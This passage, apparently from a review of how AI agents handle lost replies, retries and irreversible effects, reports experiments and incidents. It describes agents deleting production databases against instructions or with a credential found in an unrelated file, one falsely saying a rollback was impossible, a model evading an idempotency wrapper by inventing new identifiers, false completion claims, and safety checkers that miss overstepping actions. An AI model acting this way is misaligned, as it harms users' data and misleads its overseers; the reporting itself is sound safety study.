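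3. If the result is true, it reports success. If false, it resends the call under the same key. If unknown, it tries again until it reaches its limit.

The check has to cover the whole intended result. For an invoice, it confirms that the row exists with the right invoice number and amount, because a half-finished write may leave a row with fields missing.

The tests ran Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated tasks. In one, the model had to create a customer, activate the account and send one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. At the high fault level, each call had a 35% chance of a timeout after dispatch, a 25% chance of delayed visibility, a 15% chance of partial success and a 10% chance of a conflict with another change. Each percentage below comes from 25 runs.

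| Task | Fault level | Runs with duplicates: no check | Runs with duplicates: wrapper | Success: no check | Success: wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
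| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

Four of the six reductions in duplicates are statistically significant. But the comparison favors the wrapper, because the other agent was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Success is also a weak measure here, since at the high fault level the wrapped agent succeeded on every run but still repeated a side effect in a fifth of them.

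A separate experiment on the customer task removed parts of the wrapper. Retrying without a check gave about 58% success, with duplicates in 42% of runs. Checking first and retrying only if necessary gave 72% success, with duplicates in 28%. Checking and never retrying did at least as well, with 80% success and duplicates in 20%. Mansoor and colleagues treat the two versions with a check as comparable, and suggest that each retry can repair a real failure but is also another chance for a fault.

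Stronger models gain little from this procedure because they already check. Li rebuilt it and tested it on four newer models. The share of faulty runs in which every effect happened exactly once rose from 59% to 62% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and changed by no more than one percentage point for the other three. Five sentences of advice in the prompt helped MAI-Code more, raising its share to 67%. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) reports that the effect of checking on false claims about the outcome also depends on the model. Checking the result raised the score by 0.35 for a Qwen model and 0.48 for a DeepSeek model, but did not change it for a GPT model that already reported cautiously.

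Li's tests also included late commits and redelivery, which Mansoor and colleagues left out and which checking can't resolve. Even a hypothetical policy that could see every request in flight reached only 87% in these tests, and nearly all its remaining duplicates came from redelivered writes without keys. The wrapper also needs a hand-written check for every action, and it resends wrongly if that check reads outdated data and the service ignores keys.

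Another gap in the published algorithm is that the wrapper reports failure if the check still returns "unknown" at the retry limit. With the one-retry limit used in the tests, the algorithm as printed also reports failure immediately after resending, before it reads the second reply. A model that receives a false failure report may well repeat the action, as Claude Sonnet 5 often did in the AppWorld experiment. A final check and a separate "unresolved" result would fix both problems.

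### Where to spend a limited number of checks

Checks take time and may carry a fee, so a runtime can't always do them all. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove that a check has value only if its result could change the decision. If an agent would resend the renewal whatever the list showed, reading the list wouldn't reduce the expected number of duplicates. In the renewal example with 4% late commits, a read-back lets the runtime avoid involving the employee 36% of the time. That lowers the average cost from 15 dollars to 9.60, so the check is worth up to 5.40. If the list runs two minutes behind, reading it five seconds after the request is worth nothing, because it will be empty whether or not the renewal went through.

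They study outdated memories rather than timeouts. For instance, an agent might use a sixty-day-old address to ship routine documents but confirm it before shipping something valuable. In their tests, choosing checks by their value lowered the cost of checking by 34% compared with a fixed policy that had the same information, and neither policy approved a harmful action. They also show that when an error would be expensive enough, an imperfect check can't justify going ahead, so the agent should decline without running the check. The renewal has a similar limit. After an empty list, resending is better than asking only if a duplicate costs less than $240 (15/0.0625).

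Tang and Zhan's *Verify What Matters* (2026), which Li summarizes, divides a limited checking budget among an agent's actions according to the harm an error would cause later. It covers checks before an action, but the same idea applies to unknown outcomes. Suppose a runtime can make only one query and has two unanswered calls that it would otherwise resend. One call adds a note to a support ticket. There is a 50% chance that it went through, and a duplicate would cost $1. The other pays a supplier. There is a 10% chance that it went through, and a duplicate would cost $300. The expected loss from resending without checking is $0.50 for the note and $30 for the payment, so the runtime should check the payment, even though the note's outcome is more uncertain.

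A simulation in *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) supports ranking actions by harm as well as uncertainty. When the runtime ranked actions by uncertainty alone, 14.75% of simulated tasks had a seriously harmful error. With the same computing budget, the rate was 7.02% under CASEL, which weighs the chance of failure, the harm and the resources each safeguard needs. Multiplying the chance of failure by the harm gave a slightly lower rate, 5.82%, but sent 12.6% of actions to a person, compared with 8.7% under CASEL. When CASEL could only run checks, with no sandbox or human approval, the rate rose to 15.53%. The simulator assumed that a check removes 58% of errors and human approval removes 96%, so these results compare ways of allocating safeguards and don't measure how well the safeguards work.

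Agents allowed too few checks may act anyway. In *Safe Under Budget?*, a study of a small model on simulated websites, agents sometimes completed a task without the evidence its rules required, most clearly when the budget covered only some of the checks. A gate that required the evidence reduced these unsafe completions, but agents then declined more tasks when the budget was tight.

### Forbidding any action that could add a violation

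Zhu and colleagues use a stricter rule. Their runtime tracks every state of the world consistent with its observations, and rejects an action that would add a violation in any of them, however unlikely. Violations include duplicate effects, effects without permission, and steps that run before the ones they depend on.

Let *B*ₜ be the set of possible states at step *t*. After action *a* and observation *o*, the new set is

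*B*ₜ₊₁ = { *f*(*s*, *a*) : *s* ∈ *B*ₜ and obs(*s*, *a*) = *o* }.

Here obs(*s*, *a*) is what the runtime would observe if *s* were the true state, and *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that would follow, including the effects of any pending request that takes effect in the meantime. The runtime drops every state *s* for which obs(*s*, *a*) differs from what it observed, and replaces each remaining *s* with *f*(*s*, *a*). If no states remain, its description of the service must be wrong, and it stops with an error.

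For the renewal, this gives the following results when the list of charges is up to date:

| What the runtime has seen | Possible states | Resend without a key |
|---|---|---|
| A timeout | Never ran; charged; in flight | Forbidden |
| A timeout, then the charge in the list | Charged | Forbidden, and unnecessary |
| A timeout, then an empty list | Never ran; in flight | Forbidden |
| A timeout, then an empty list after the service's time limit | Never ran | Allowed |

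Resending under a valid key can't add a charge in any of these states, so the rule allows it throughout. Liu and colleagues write the same condition for a single retry *a*, given an observation *o* and a tool contract *c*:

ProtectedReplay(*a*, *c*) ∨ ∀*w* ∈ *W*(*o*, *c*): Terminal(*w*) ∧ EffectFree(*w*)

A retry is allowed only if the key protects it or the original request has ended without an effect in every possible world. This condition forbids an unprotected retry whether the chance of a late commit is 6.25% or 0.01%.

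Zhu and colleagues' runtime reports a task as complete only with a certificate. The certificate requires that, in every possible state, the task has reached its goal within its limits and will stay that way as each request the service has already accepted takes effect. Comparing final totals isn't enough, because a traveller with a hotel cancellation and a new booking both pending will end up with one room but have none for a while in between. Under this requirement, a pending request with no known time limit blocks the certificate indefinitely.

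The guarantee follows from how the runtime updates the set. If the true state is in the set at the start and the service behaves as described, the observation predicted from the true state always matches the actual one, so the runtime never drops that state. Anything that holds in every state in the set therefore holds in the true state.

### Results for the strict rule

Zhu and colleagues first ran the rule without a language model on 37 simulated cases. They compared a planner that looked up to six moves ahead with three simpler policies. One worked through fixed rules based on the tool contract, one queried before doing anything else, and one picked the best single next move. All four completed 28 of the 37 cases with a certificate. A policy that stopped immediately completed two.

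The planner used 188 units of simulated fees, compared with 192 for the fixed rules, but it took 9.5 seconds to choose its moves, while the rules took 0.14. An earlier version had completed only 27 cases because it compared moves searched to different depths. Most of the nine failures came from the services or the starting conditions. Three cases offered no query, two had effects that arrived after the deadline, and two already had a duplicate or a risk of one. No policy added a violation, but they all shared the same safety check, so this result doesn't favour any of them.

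The second experiment ran two small open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, on 29 of the same cases, for a total of 58 pairs of runs. The model saw the evidence and the possible actions in both runs of a pair, but saw the planner's recommended next move in only one. The safety check could block any action the model proposed.

| | Evidence only | Evidence and planner's advice |
|---|---|---|
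| Certified completions | 9 of 58 | 30 of 58 |
| Goal reached by the deadline | 15 of 58 | 33 of 58 |
| Actions proposed | 399 | 272 |
| Unsafe proposals blocked | 317 | 123 |
| False claims of completion | 218 | 76 |

The version with advice completed more cases, including every case that the version without advice completed, and the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0078). The difference came from 8 of the 19 types of task, including expired keys and a set of dependent stock updates. On the other 11 types, each version completed 9 of 30 cases.

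The advice may not have needed to come from a planner. Zhu and colleagues didn't give the models advice from the fixed rules, which had done just as well as the planner without a model. Those rules failed only nine of the original 37 cases, so they must have completed at least 20 of the 29 used here (69%). The models with advice completed 52%, although they were limited to eight proposals per run. For this kind of decision, a runtime might do better to carry out the recommended move itself than to pass it to a small model.

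### Choosing between the rules

The expected-cost rule requires probabilities that nobody has measured for most services. A company could estimate them from its own records by tracing what happened to each timed-out request. To be 95% confident that late commits follow fewer than 5% of timeouts with an empty list, it would need 59 such timeouts in a row with no late commit. If a duplicate cost 3,000 dollars instead of 300, the threshold would fall to 0.5% and the company would need about 600. Few tools produce that many timeouts under stable conditions, and an outage could suddenly change the rate of late commits.

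The strict rule can be very expensive when the risk is small. Suppose 1,000 renewals time out, every list is empty, and 0.1% of the requests are still in flight with no known time limit. Resending all 1,000 would cause about one duplicate, costing $300. The strict rule would either send all 1,000 to an employee, at a cost of $15,000, or leave them unpaid. If 10% were in flight, resending would cost $30,000 and the strict rule would be cheaper.

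The strict rule can determine what is safe without probabilities, but it requires a complete list of possible states. In the experiments, the runtime had this list and more, including the possible results of each future attempt, which ordinary tool contracts don't provide. If the list omits late commits, the strict rule allows the same dangerous retry as an expected-cost rule that assigns them zero probability.

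Wang and colleagues designed a gate that could combine the two. It lets an action proceed only if the expected loss is acceptable and the chance of a loss above a set size is below a limit. If that limit is zero, the gate blocks any action that could cause such a loss in a state with nonzero estimated probability, which is close to the strict rule. A company could set the limit at zero for bank transfers and at a few percent for calendar entries.

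## Recorded runs and incident reports

A company choosing between these rules needs to know how often failures occur, and so far every failure rate has come from faults that experimenters introduced deliberately. Recorded runs and incident reports cover unplanned failures. Recorded runs preserve each step an agent took, so researchers can search them for failures afterwards.

### Code that failed halfway

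In AppWorld, one block of an agent's code might add a product to a cart, create an address and place an order. If the order fails, the first two changes stand. Trofimov and Novikov counted such blocks in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* and measured how often the agent's next steps do harm. An ordinary error in the agent's own code can cause these partial completions, even when no reply is lost. The agent could often have found out what had happened by reading the shop's state.

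Trofimov and Novikov drew 200 episodes at random, 100 from models released before 2025 and 100 from later ones. AppWorld can replay a recorded run, so they reran each episode and saved the databases before the failed block, after it, and at the end of the run. They compared the first two copies to see whether the failed block had changed anything, and confirmed that it had in 145 episodes. They then compared the last two to see what the agent changed afterwards. Two language models separately judged whether the task allowed those changes, and one author reviewed the disagreements, all the harmful cases and a sample of the rest.

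Of the 143 confirmed episodes that could be judged, 30 (21%) led to a harmful recovery, and in all 30 the damage remained when the run ended. The rate was 29.5% for older models and 14.6% for newer ones. Older models produced 73% of all candidate episodes but only half of those sampled. Correcting for this raises the estimated overall rate to 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries duplicated an effect. Four deleted something unrelated to the task, such as the contents of a shopping cart that existed before the run began. The other six made a new change that was wrong. One agent ordered a product nobody had asked for, and another saved an address with the text of a message where the street should be. Some of these might have happened without the earlier failure, since agents also make ordinary planning mistakes. The study has no comparison group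 of similar runs without a failed block, and Trofimov and Novikov don't claim that the failure was the only cause.

The estimate also applies mostly to shopping. The saved copies only partly covered the mail, file and payment applications, so 136 of the 145 confirmed episodes concern the shop. Another 48 episodes could be judged but not confirmed. Of these, 20 (42%) were judged harmful, and 15 of those 20 followed writes to the other three applications. The rate for email and payments could therefore be higher, but this study can't establish that.

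### Why watching for repeats missed most of the harm

A runtime could try to catch these mistakes by watching for repeated calls. Trofimov and Novikov tested a rule that raises an alarm if, in the first block after the failure, the agent calls a tool that the failed block had already used successfully to create or add something. The alarms were right 91% of the time, and the rule caught 75% of duplications.

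The whole sample, including episodes without a confirmed change, contained 51 harmful recoveries, and the rule caught 21 (41%). Of the 30 it missed, 23 were deletions or wrong first changes, which no search for repeats can find because the harmful call is the first of its kind. The other seven were duplications that came later than the next block or used a different tool. In the newer half of the sample, only a quarter of the harm was duplication, and the rule caught 15% of it.

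Comparing the state of the databases with the task works better, but if the comparison doesn't cover everything, an empty result can mislead in the same way as an empty read-back. An early version of the researchers' program skipped large tables, so it showed no change in any shopping cart. The researchers also initially labelled seven episodes harmless because the comparison found no changes, but the agent had written to tables that weren't included.

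### Keys from the model and keys from the content

Trofimov and Novikov ran a pilot to test whether identifiers chosen by the model would prevent such harm. They used gpt-oss-20b to resume 17 episodes just after the failed block. A wrapper around the tools returned the stored result whenever the model reused an identifier. Six of the 17 continuations were harmful without the wrapper and five with it, a difference well within chance.

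One possible reason was that the model bypassed the wrapper in 503 of 823 attempts to change something. But when the researchers blocked all such attempts, seven continuations were harmful, and the model was still inventing a new identifier for each write. In ten episodes, the researchers labelled the earlier calls themselves. The wrapper then refused three attempts to repeat finished work, but the model got past each refusal by choosing another identifier.

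The runtime could instead derive the key from the content of the call. Trofimov and Novikov didn't run this option live, but they checked which harmful writes would have matched an earlier successful call in the same episode. Their strictest key uses every argument except login details. The loosest uses only the fields that name an object, a quantity or an amount. The table shows the number of recoveries in which every harmful write would have matched.

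| Kind of harm | Harmful recoveries | All writes matched, strictest key | All writes matched, loosest key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | 20 | 14 | 16 |
| Deletion | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong first change | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The same keys would also have matched about 250 writes that the tasks required, all of them changes to a cart. These writes occurred in 30 episodes, 23 of which were free of harm. For example, after the shop rejects an order, the agent may clear the cart and then need to add the same product again. With a content key, the shop would return the earlier success message and leave the cart empty. The loosest key catches copies of an address under new names only because it ignores the name and street, so it would also refuse a real second address.

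Little of this evidence concerns current models. Only 9 of the 200 episodes come from models released in 2026, and one set-up with gpt-oss-20b supplied 77 of the 143 episodes that the researchers could judge. The other newer models contributed five, one of them harmful. Li's finding that frontier models nearly always read back after a lost acknowledgement suggests that they would duplicate less often here too. But LIMBO wasn't designed to measure deletions or wrong first changes, so the finding is not evidence about either.

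Other collections of recorded runs contain hardly any effects on outside systems. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question answering and programming in sandboxes. In 92 of them, no action touched a shared or third-party system. The agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, and no response fully removed the error. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it excludes any run in which the agent repaired its mistake and finished the task.

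The recorded source of a failure can also be wrong. In 25 of the 58 runs in one collection, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent, and the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators attributed the failure to an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of these 25 runs.

### Eight anomalies at the tool boundary

In their other paper, Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways that outside effects can end up inconsistent with a task's result, even when each call succeeds.

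| Anomaly | Example | What the tool or service would have to offer |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | A retry pays an invoice twice | A way to recognize the same logical operation |
| Missing effect | The runtime assumes a payment went through and closes an unpaid order | An authoritative answer about the outcome |
| Orphaned compensation | The runtime refunds a payment that may not have happened | A refund that first checks for the payment |
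| Residue | An abandoned trip leaves a non-refundable flight | A working reversal, or staging |
| Premature effect | An offer letter goes out before approval of the hire, which then fails | A preview, or a hold that expires |
| Contaminated effect | An invitation names a room that another branch of the task reserved and later released | A record of which effects depend on which |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible edits based on the same version | Ordered access to the shared file |
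| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer before the sender withdraws it | Control over when outsiders see the offer |

The first three items on the list come from acting on an unknown outcome, the next three arise inside a single task, and the last two involve other agents or people. Trofimov and Novikov compared six existing systems, including Atomix and Cordon, with the list. None of the systems covers all eight items, and none controls how outsiders react.

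The list deliberately leaves out planning mistakes, such as the wrong orders in AppWorld. A tool with a perfect contract would still have accepted those orders.

The same paper gives counts that the Model Context Protocol project's own post on tool hints lacked. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov queried the servers in the official registry that offer remote access and collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools. Of these, 26% had no hints, but that share rises to 47% without one publisher, which supplied 45% of the tools and fills in every hint on each of them. Only 12.9% of all tools carried a usable hint about whether they might destroy something, because that hint has no meaning for a tool that only reads. No hint can describe a status query or a way to reverse the action. The researchers didn't call any of the tools, so how often the hints are accurate is unknown.

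### A software platform's log of failures

*Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) describes 147 incidents on a production platform where agents write, test and repair software. The platform's developers recorded the incidents as they diagnosed them, and in many cases confirmed a cause by removing the fix and watching the failure return.

In one incident, an agent assigned to check other agents' work made the same tool call 54 times in eleven minutes. Each call succeeded, so safeguards that count errors did not trigger, and the loop ended only when a person stopped the run. The repetition was apparently harmless apart from the waste, but the same safeguards would not have stopped the agent from sending an email or ordering stock 54 times.

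Another failure looked like a duplicated effect but was caused by old log entries. A test checked that a service had published one event, and found three. The service was working properly, but the test was reading a log that the platform never cleared between attempts. Over four hours, 21 events from six attempts had built up in it, so the agent couldn't pass the test however good its code was. A runtime that reconciles against such a log has to match each entry to the attempt that produced it, or it may compensate for effects that were correct.

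The platform does prevent duplicates of its own recovery actions, for which its developers had defined keys in advance. The event log problem involved a type of effect that nobody had thought to list. According to Shaikh and colleagues, such omissions are hard to avoid with agents because agents choose their operations while running.

Overly strict controls also caused damage. One rule was meant to stop repairs that made no progress, but it compared only the names of the failing checks. Those names stayed the same however many faults the agent had fixed, so the rule ended every repair on the third round. One run had all six of its components complete at one point but finished with only three. In the worst of twelve cases where a control blocked correct work, an agent used 107 turns without getting a single change accepted.

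Shaikh and colleagues warn against using these incidents to estimate how often such failures occur. The team tended to record interesting failures and fix routine ones without recording them. It also diagnosed its own system, which enforces more rules than most platforms and so has more chances to block good work. The study documents that these failures happen but doesn't measure how much the proposed remedies help. One remedy, a ledger that would recognize repeated effects, didn't exist yet.

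### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost more than 460 million dollars. This is the costliest well-documented case of unwanted repeats, though it involved no language model. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how it happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

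Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the market. A feature called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using the feature in 2003 but left it in the program. In 2005, it moved the counter to another part of the code without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On that server, the switch turned on Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete. It received 212 customer orders, which resulted in about four million trades, or roughly 19,000 for each order.

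Knight's system received the market's replies, and one part of it registered that the customers' orders were complete, but that part didn't pass this on to the router. An agent runtime would have the same fault if it logged a confirmed payment but its retry loop never read the log.

Knight's staff didn't know where the trades were coming from. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Later, staff saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of 2 million dollars. The limit wasn't linked to the router, so exceeding it didn't stop the trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse because those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

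Knight also couldn't undo the trades by itself. They left it owning about 3.5 billion dollars of stock it didn't want and owing another 3.15 billion dollars' worth that it had sold without holding. To close these positions, Knight had to trade again at whatever price the market offered, which is a compensation in the saga sense, and it lost the 460 million dollars doing so. The SEC (2013) also announced a 12-million-dollar settlement.

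### Replit, 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, wrote on X that a Replit coding agent had deleted his project's production database, despite instructions not to change anything. According to Lemkin, the agent then told him that a rollback couldn't restore the data. He tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion, called it unacceptable and promised to separate test databases from production ones.

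Lemkin knew the deletion had happened but not whether anyone could reverse it. The agent wrongly guessed that it was irreversible and presented this as fact. If he had believed it, he might have started rebuilding the data by hand. A runtime shouldn't rely on a model to determine whether an action happened or whether it can be reversed. It should get information about reversibility from the tool's contract or the service's operator.

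### PocketOS, 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published an account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Abdelwahab published one for the hosting company, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

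Crane writes that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It searched for another credential and found a Railway access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains. The agent used it to delete a storage volume with a single call, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Some later retellings get details wrong. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent used a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, but Crane and Abdelwahab both print the same command, which is addressed to Railway. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, which supplied only the model. Crane claims that every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed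 but that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token could do far more than its purpose required.

The volume's backups were deleted with it because, according to Crane, Railway stored them in the same volume. PocketOS restored the newest copy he could use, which was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, rental companies couldn't find the bookings of customers who were at the counter. Crane helped them reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything else.

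Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, and Abdelwahab reports that the customer has all its data back. Tom's Hardware described the data as restored, apparently in full, and Mallett dates the recovery to two days after the deletion. Crane's post predates the recovery, so it makes the permanent loss look larger than it was. Articles that mention only the recovery leave out the weekend of manual work.

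Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on its website, but a deletion made through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the interface. A runtime that had classified "delete volume" as reversible based on the website would have been wrong about deletions made through the interface, so each tool's contract should state the undo period for the route it uses.

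Restoring an old database also leaves later changes to reconcile. Some new customers were missing from the three-month-old copy, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected matching the two sets of records to take weeks. Once PocketOS got the full data back, it presumably also had to merge in the bookings its customers had entered since the deletion.

Crane's post quotes the agent's later explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is plausible, but the agent wrote it in answer to a question, so it isn't a record of what led to the call. The command and the token's permissions are much firmer evidence.

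### Cases from the second half of 2026

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, July 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. The backups restored only part of the data.

In October, a Swedish television production lost the finished edit of a whole season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. A backup system had failed, so nobody could restore the edit. The raw footage survived, but the producers had to repeat months of work to cut the season again, which is forward recovery in saga terms.

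The cause is disputed. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server was to blame. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". Both could be true if a person gave an agent access it shouldn't have had, but the published facts don't show whether that happened.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, was luckier because he recovered his files through Dropbox. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes in November. The agent had evidently not destroyed Dropbox's copies. PocketOS recovered in much the same way, from copies that the use of its own token had not made inaccessible.

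### What incident reports leave out

None of the AI incidents above began with an unanswered request. As far as the accounts show, the deletions went through, and the people affected soon knew it. They were unsure whether anyone could reverse the damage. These cases therefore provide useful evidence about backups, permissions and irreversible effects, but almost none about lost acknowledgements or late commits. The Knight Capital incident is closer to an unknown outcome, since the router lacked information about completed trades.

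This may be because some accidents are easier to notice than others. An empty database stops a business at once, but a second charge of 12 dollars may look like a normal purchase until somebody compares two sets of records. The company operating the agent might not notice either, since Li's agents usually reported such tasks as completed. The lack of published reports about small duplicates therefore doesn't show whether they are rare or common but unnoticed.

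Successful recoveries are missing for a different reason. If a runtime checks a timed-out payment, finds the charge and stops, there is no accident to report. Baude's story became public only because he chose to share it as a warning. We can't use incident reports to estimate what share of failures a safeguard handles, because they mostly cover the failures it missed.

Incident reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar tasks agents completed without trouble. Counting articles would be worse, because much of the PocketOS coverage repeats one post by Crane. Some reports are also impossible to check. For example, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relies on a Reddit post that the poster has since deleted.

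A company could measure its own rate of duplicate payments by comparing its runtime's log with the payment company's ledger. If it checked 3,000 randomly chosen payments and found no duplicates, it could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of all its payments had a duplicate. The sample would have to include payments that the agent had reported as successful.

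## Approval, stopping and rollback promises when effects cannot be undone

A company can find duplicates by comparing its own log with a payment company's ledger, but only after they have happened. That is soon enough for a charge, which the company can refund, but not for an email. By definition, a person's decision about an irreversible effect matters only before the runtime releases the request. Which actions need approval and how carefully people review them are partly empirical questions, and there is less evidence on those.

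### What an approval should name

A user who answers "yes, renew it" has agreed to one charge. Afterwards the price may change, the runtime may have to retry, or the model may rewrite the request. The runtime can guard against all three by recording the approval and comparing every outgoing request with that record.

| The approval names | Entry for the subscription renewal | Mistake it prevents |
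|---|---|---|
| Action | Renew for one year | The agent upgrades the plan instead |
| Target | Subscription sub_99 and one particular card | The agent charges another customer |
| Amount | Exactly 1,200 dollars, tax included | The price rises while the user is deciding |
| Idempotency key | K | The agent charges twice on one approval |
| Expiry | 5:00 p.m. today | The agent sends the request next week, after the customer has left |

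Because the approval names key K, the runtime can resend the renewal under that key without further approval. A request under any other key needs a new approval, even if everything else matches. The approval should expire before the payment company deletes its record of K. Otherwise, a late resend could make a duplicate payment that the approval still covers.

Approval for an email has to cover the exact text and the recipients. The runtime can store the approved draft and send only that draft, so that any later version the model writes goes back to the user for approval.

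Ordinary code can do most of this comparison, and there is some evidence that models do it badly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that checks whether a coding agent's actions go beyond what the user authorized. The checker let through 17% of 52 real overstepping actions, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated something else as consent. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

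### Authority at acceptance and at effect

Zhu and colleagues distinguish between checking permission when a request is accepted and checking it when the request takes effect, a difference that also matters when a user withdraws an approval. Suppose the runtime sends an approved bank transfer at 4:55, the user withdraws the approval at 4:57, and the transfer takes effect at 5:10. If the bank checks permission on acceptance, it will carry out the transfer anyway, whereas if it checks at 5:10, it can still refuse, provided it has learned of the withdrawal. The runtime therefore has to notify the bank as well as update its own records.

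An expiry time is sent with the request, so no second message has to reach the bank. If the bank checks the expiry time when the request takes effect, this also limits late commits.

The drawback of time-limited authority is that it can expire in the middle of a task. If the flight booking takes effect at 4:58 and the hotel refuses at 5:01 because the agent's authority has expired, the task is left half done. An agent's permission to cancel should therefore outlast its permission to book.

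*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies expiry to permissions passed along a chain of agents. Each agent's authority is the overlap of the permissions along the chain, excluding any that have expired. If a user allows a planning agent to spend 1,500 dollars on travel, and that agent allows a booking agent to spend 1,000 on hotels until five o'clock, the booking agent can't buy a flight. Tallam also includes responses between approval and refusal, such as pausing, narrowing the agent's permissions or deferring the action.

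In tests, the core program applied the overlap rule correctly every time and took less than ten microseconds per decision. Tallam did not test the full design with a live agent, and argues for its guarantees without formally proving them.

Under this design, no action goes ahead unless every relevant check approves it. That is sensible for a purchase, but refusing a cancellation can also do harm. If the identity service is down at 5:50 and the hotel's cancellation fee rises at 6:00, the rule can delay the cancellation until the traveller owes the higher fee.

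### The case against approving everything

The simplest policy is to ask a person to approve every action. The best usage data on how many of those actions would be irreversible comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used Anthropic's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

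Both figures are a model's estimates. In Anthropic's checks, Claude sometimes incorrectly identified human involvement in calls that had none, so 73% is probably too high. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, and Anthropic couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones.

The 0.8% is also a share of calls, not of tasks. If every task took 50 calls and each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of tasks would include at least one irreversible call. Such calls probably cluster in certain jobs, like answering customers' emails, where the share would be much higher.

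Delay is the most obvious objection to requiring approval for every call. At 30 seconds per approval, a task with 200 calls would take somebody 100 minutes to approve. Requiring approval for only 0.8% of the calls would take less than a minute on average. Slow approval can also leave work half done. For example, a hotel's 20-minute hold may expire while the agent waits for permission to book the flight.

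Habituation is harder to measure. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts and stop paying close attention over time. The acceptance rate alone isn't enough to show that attention drops, since attentive users would also accept 93% of proposals if 93% were sensible. An experimenter could measure attention by planting harmful proposals among ordinary ones and counting how many of the harmful ones users approve.

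Experienced users supervise Claude Code differently from new users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that people mainly need to be able to intervene when it matters.

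Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in fewer approval prompts. It also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review code before releasing it. Its argument is convincing for reversible actions. But a user who interrupts two seconds after an email has gone out is too late, however closely they were watching, so users can intervene in the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible only if the agent asks them first.

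Requiring approval for every action has one advantage, since nobody has to know in advance which actions are irreversible. A selective gate would have allowed PocketOS's volume deletion if it had classed the deletion as reversible. But a person who has just approved 150 harmless calls might also approve the deletion.

Companies have also reduced the number of approval requests by having a model review actions first. Anthropic's checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Cursor reports that its checker blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once. These figures are good evidence that such checkers can work without interrupting people often. They don't measure how many irreversible mistakes get through, and Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with its checker on high-stakes systems. A runtime that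 stages its effects can instead request approval once, showing the user all the waiting emails and payments together.

### Judging reversibility before acting

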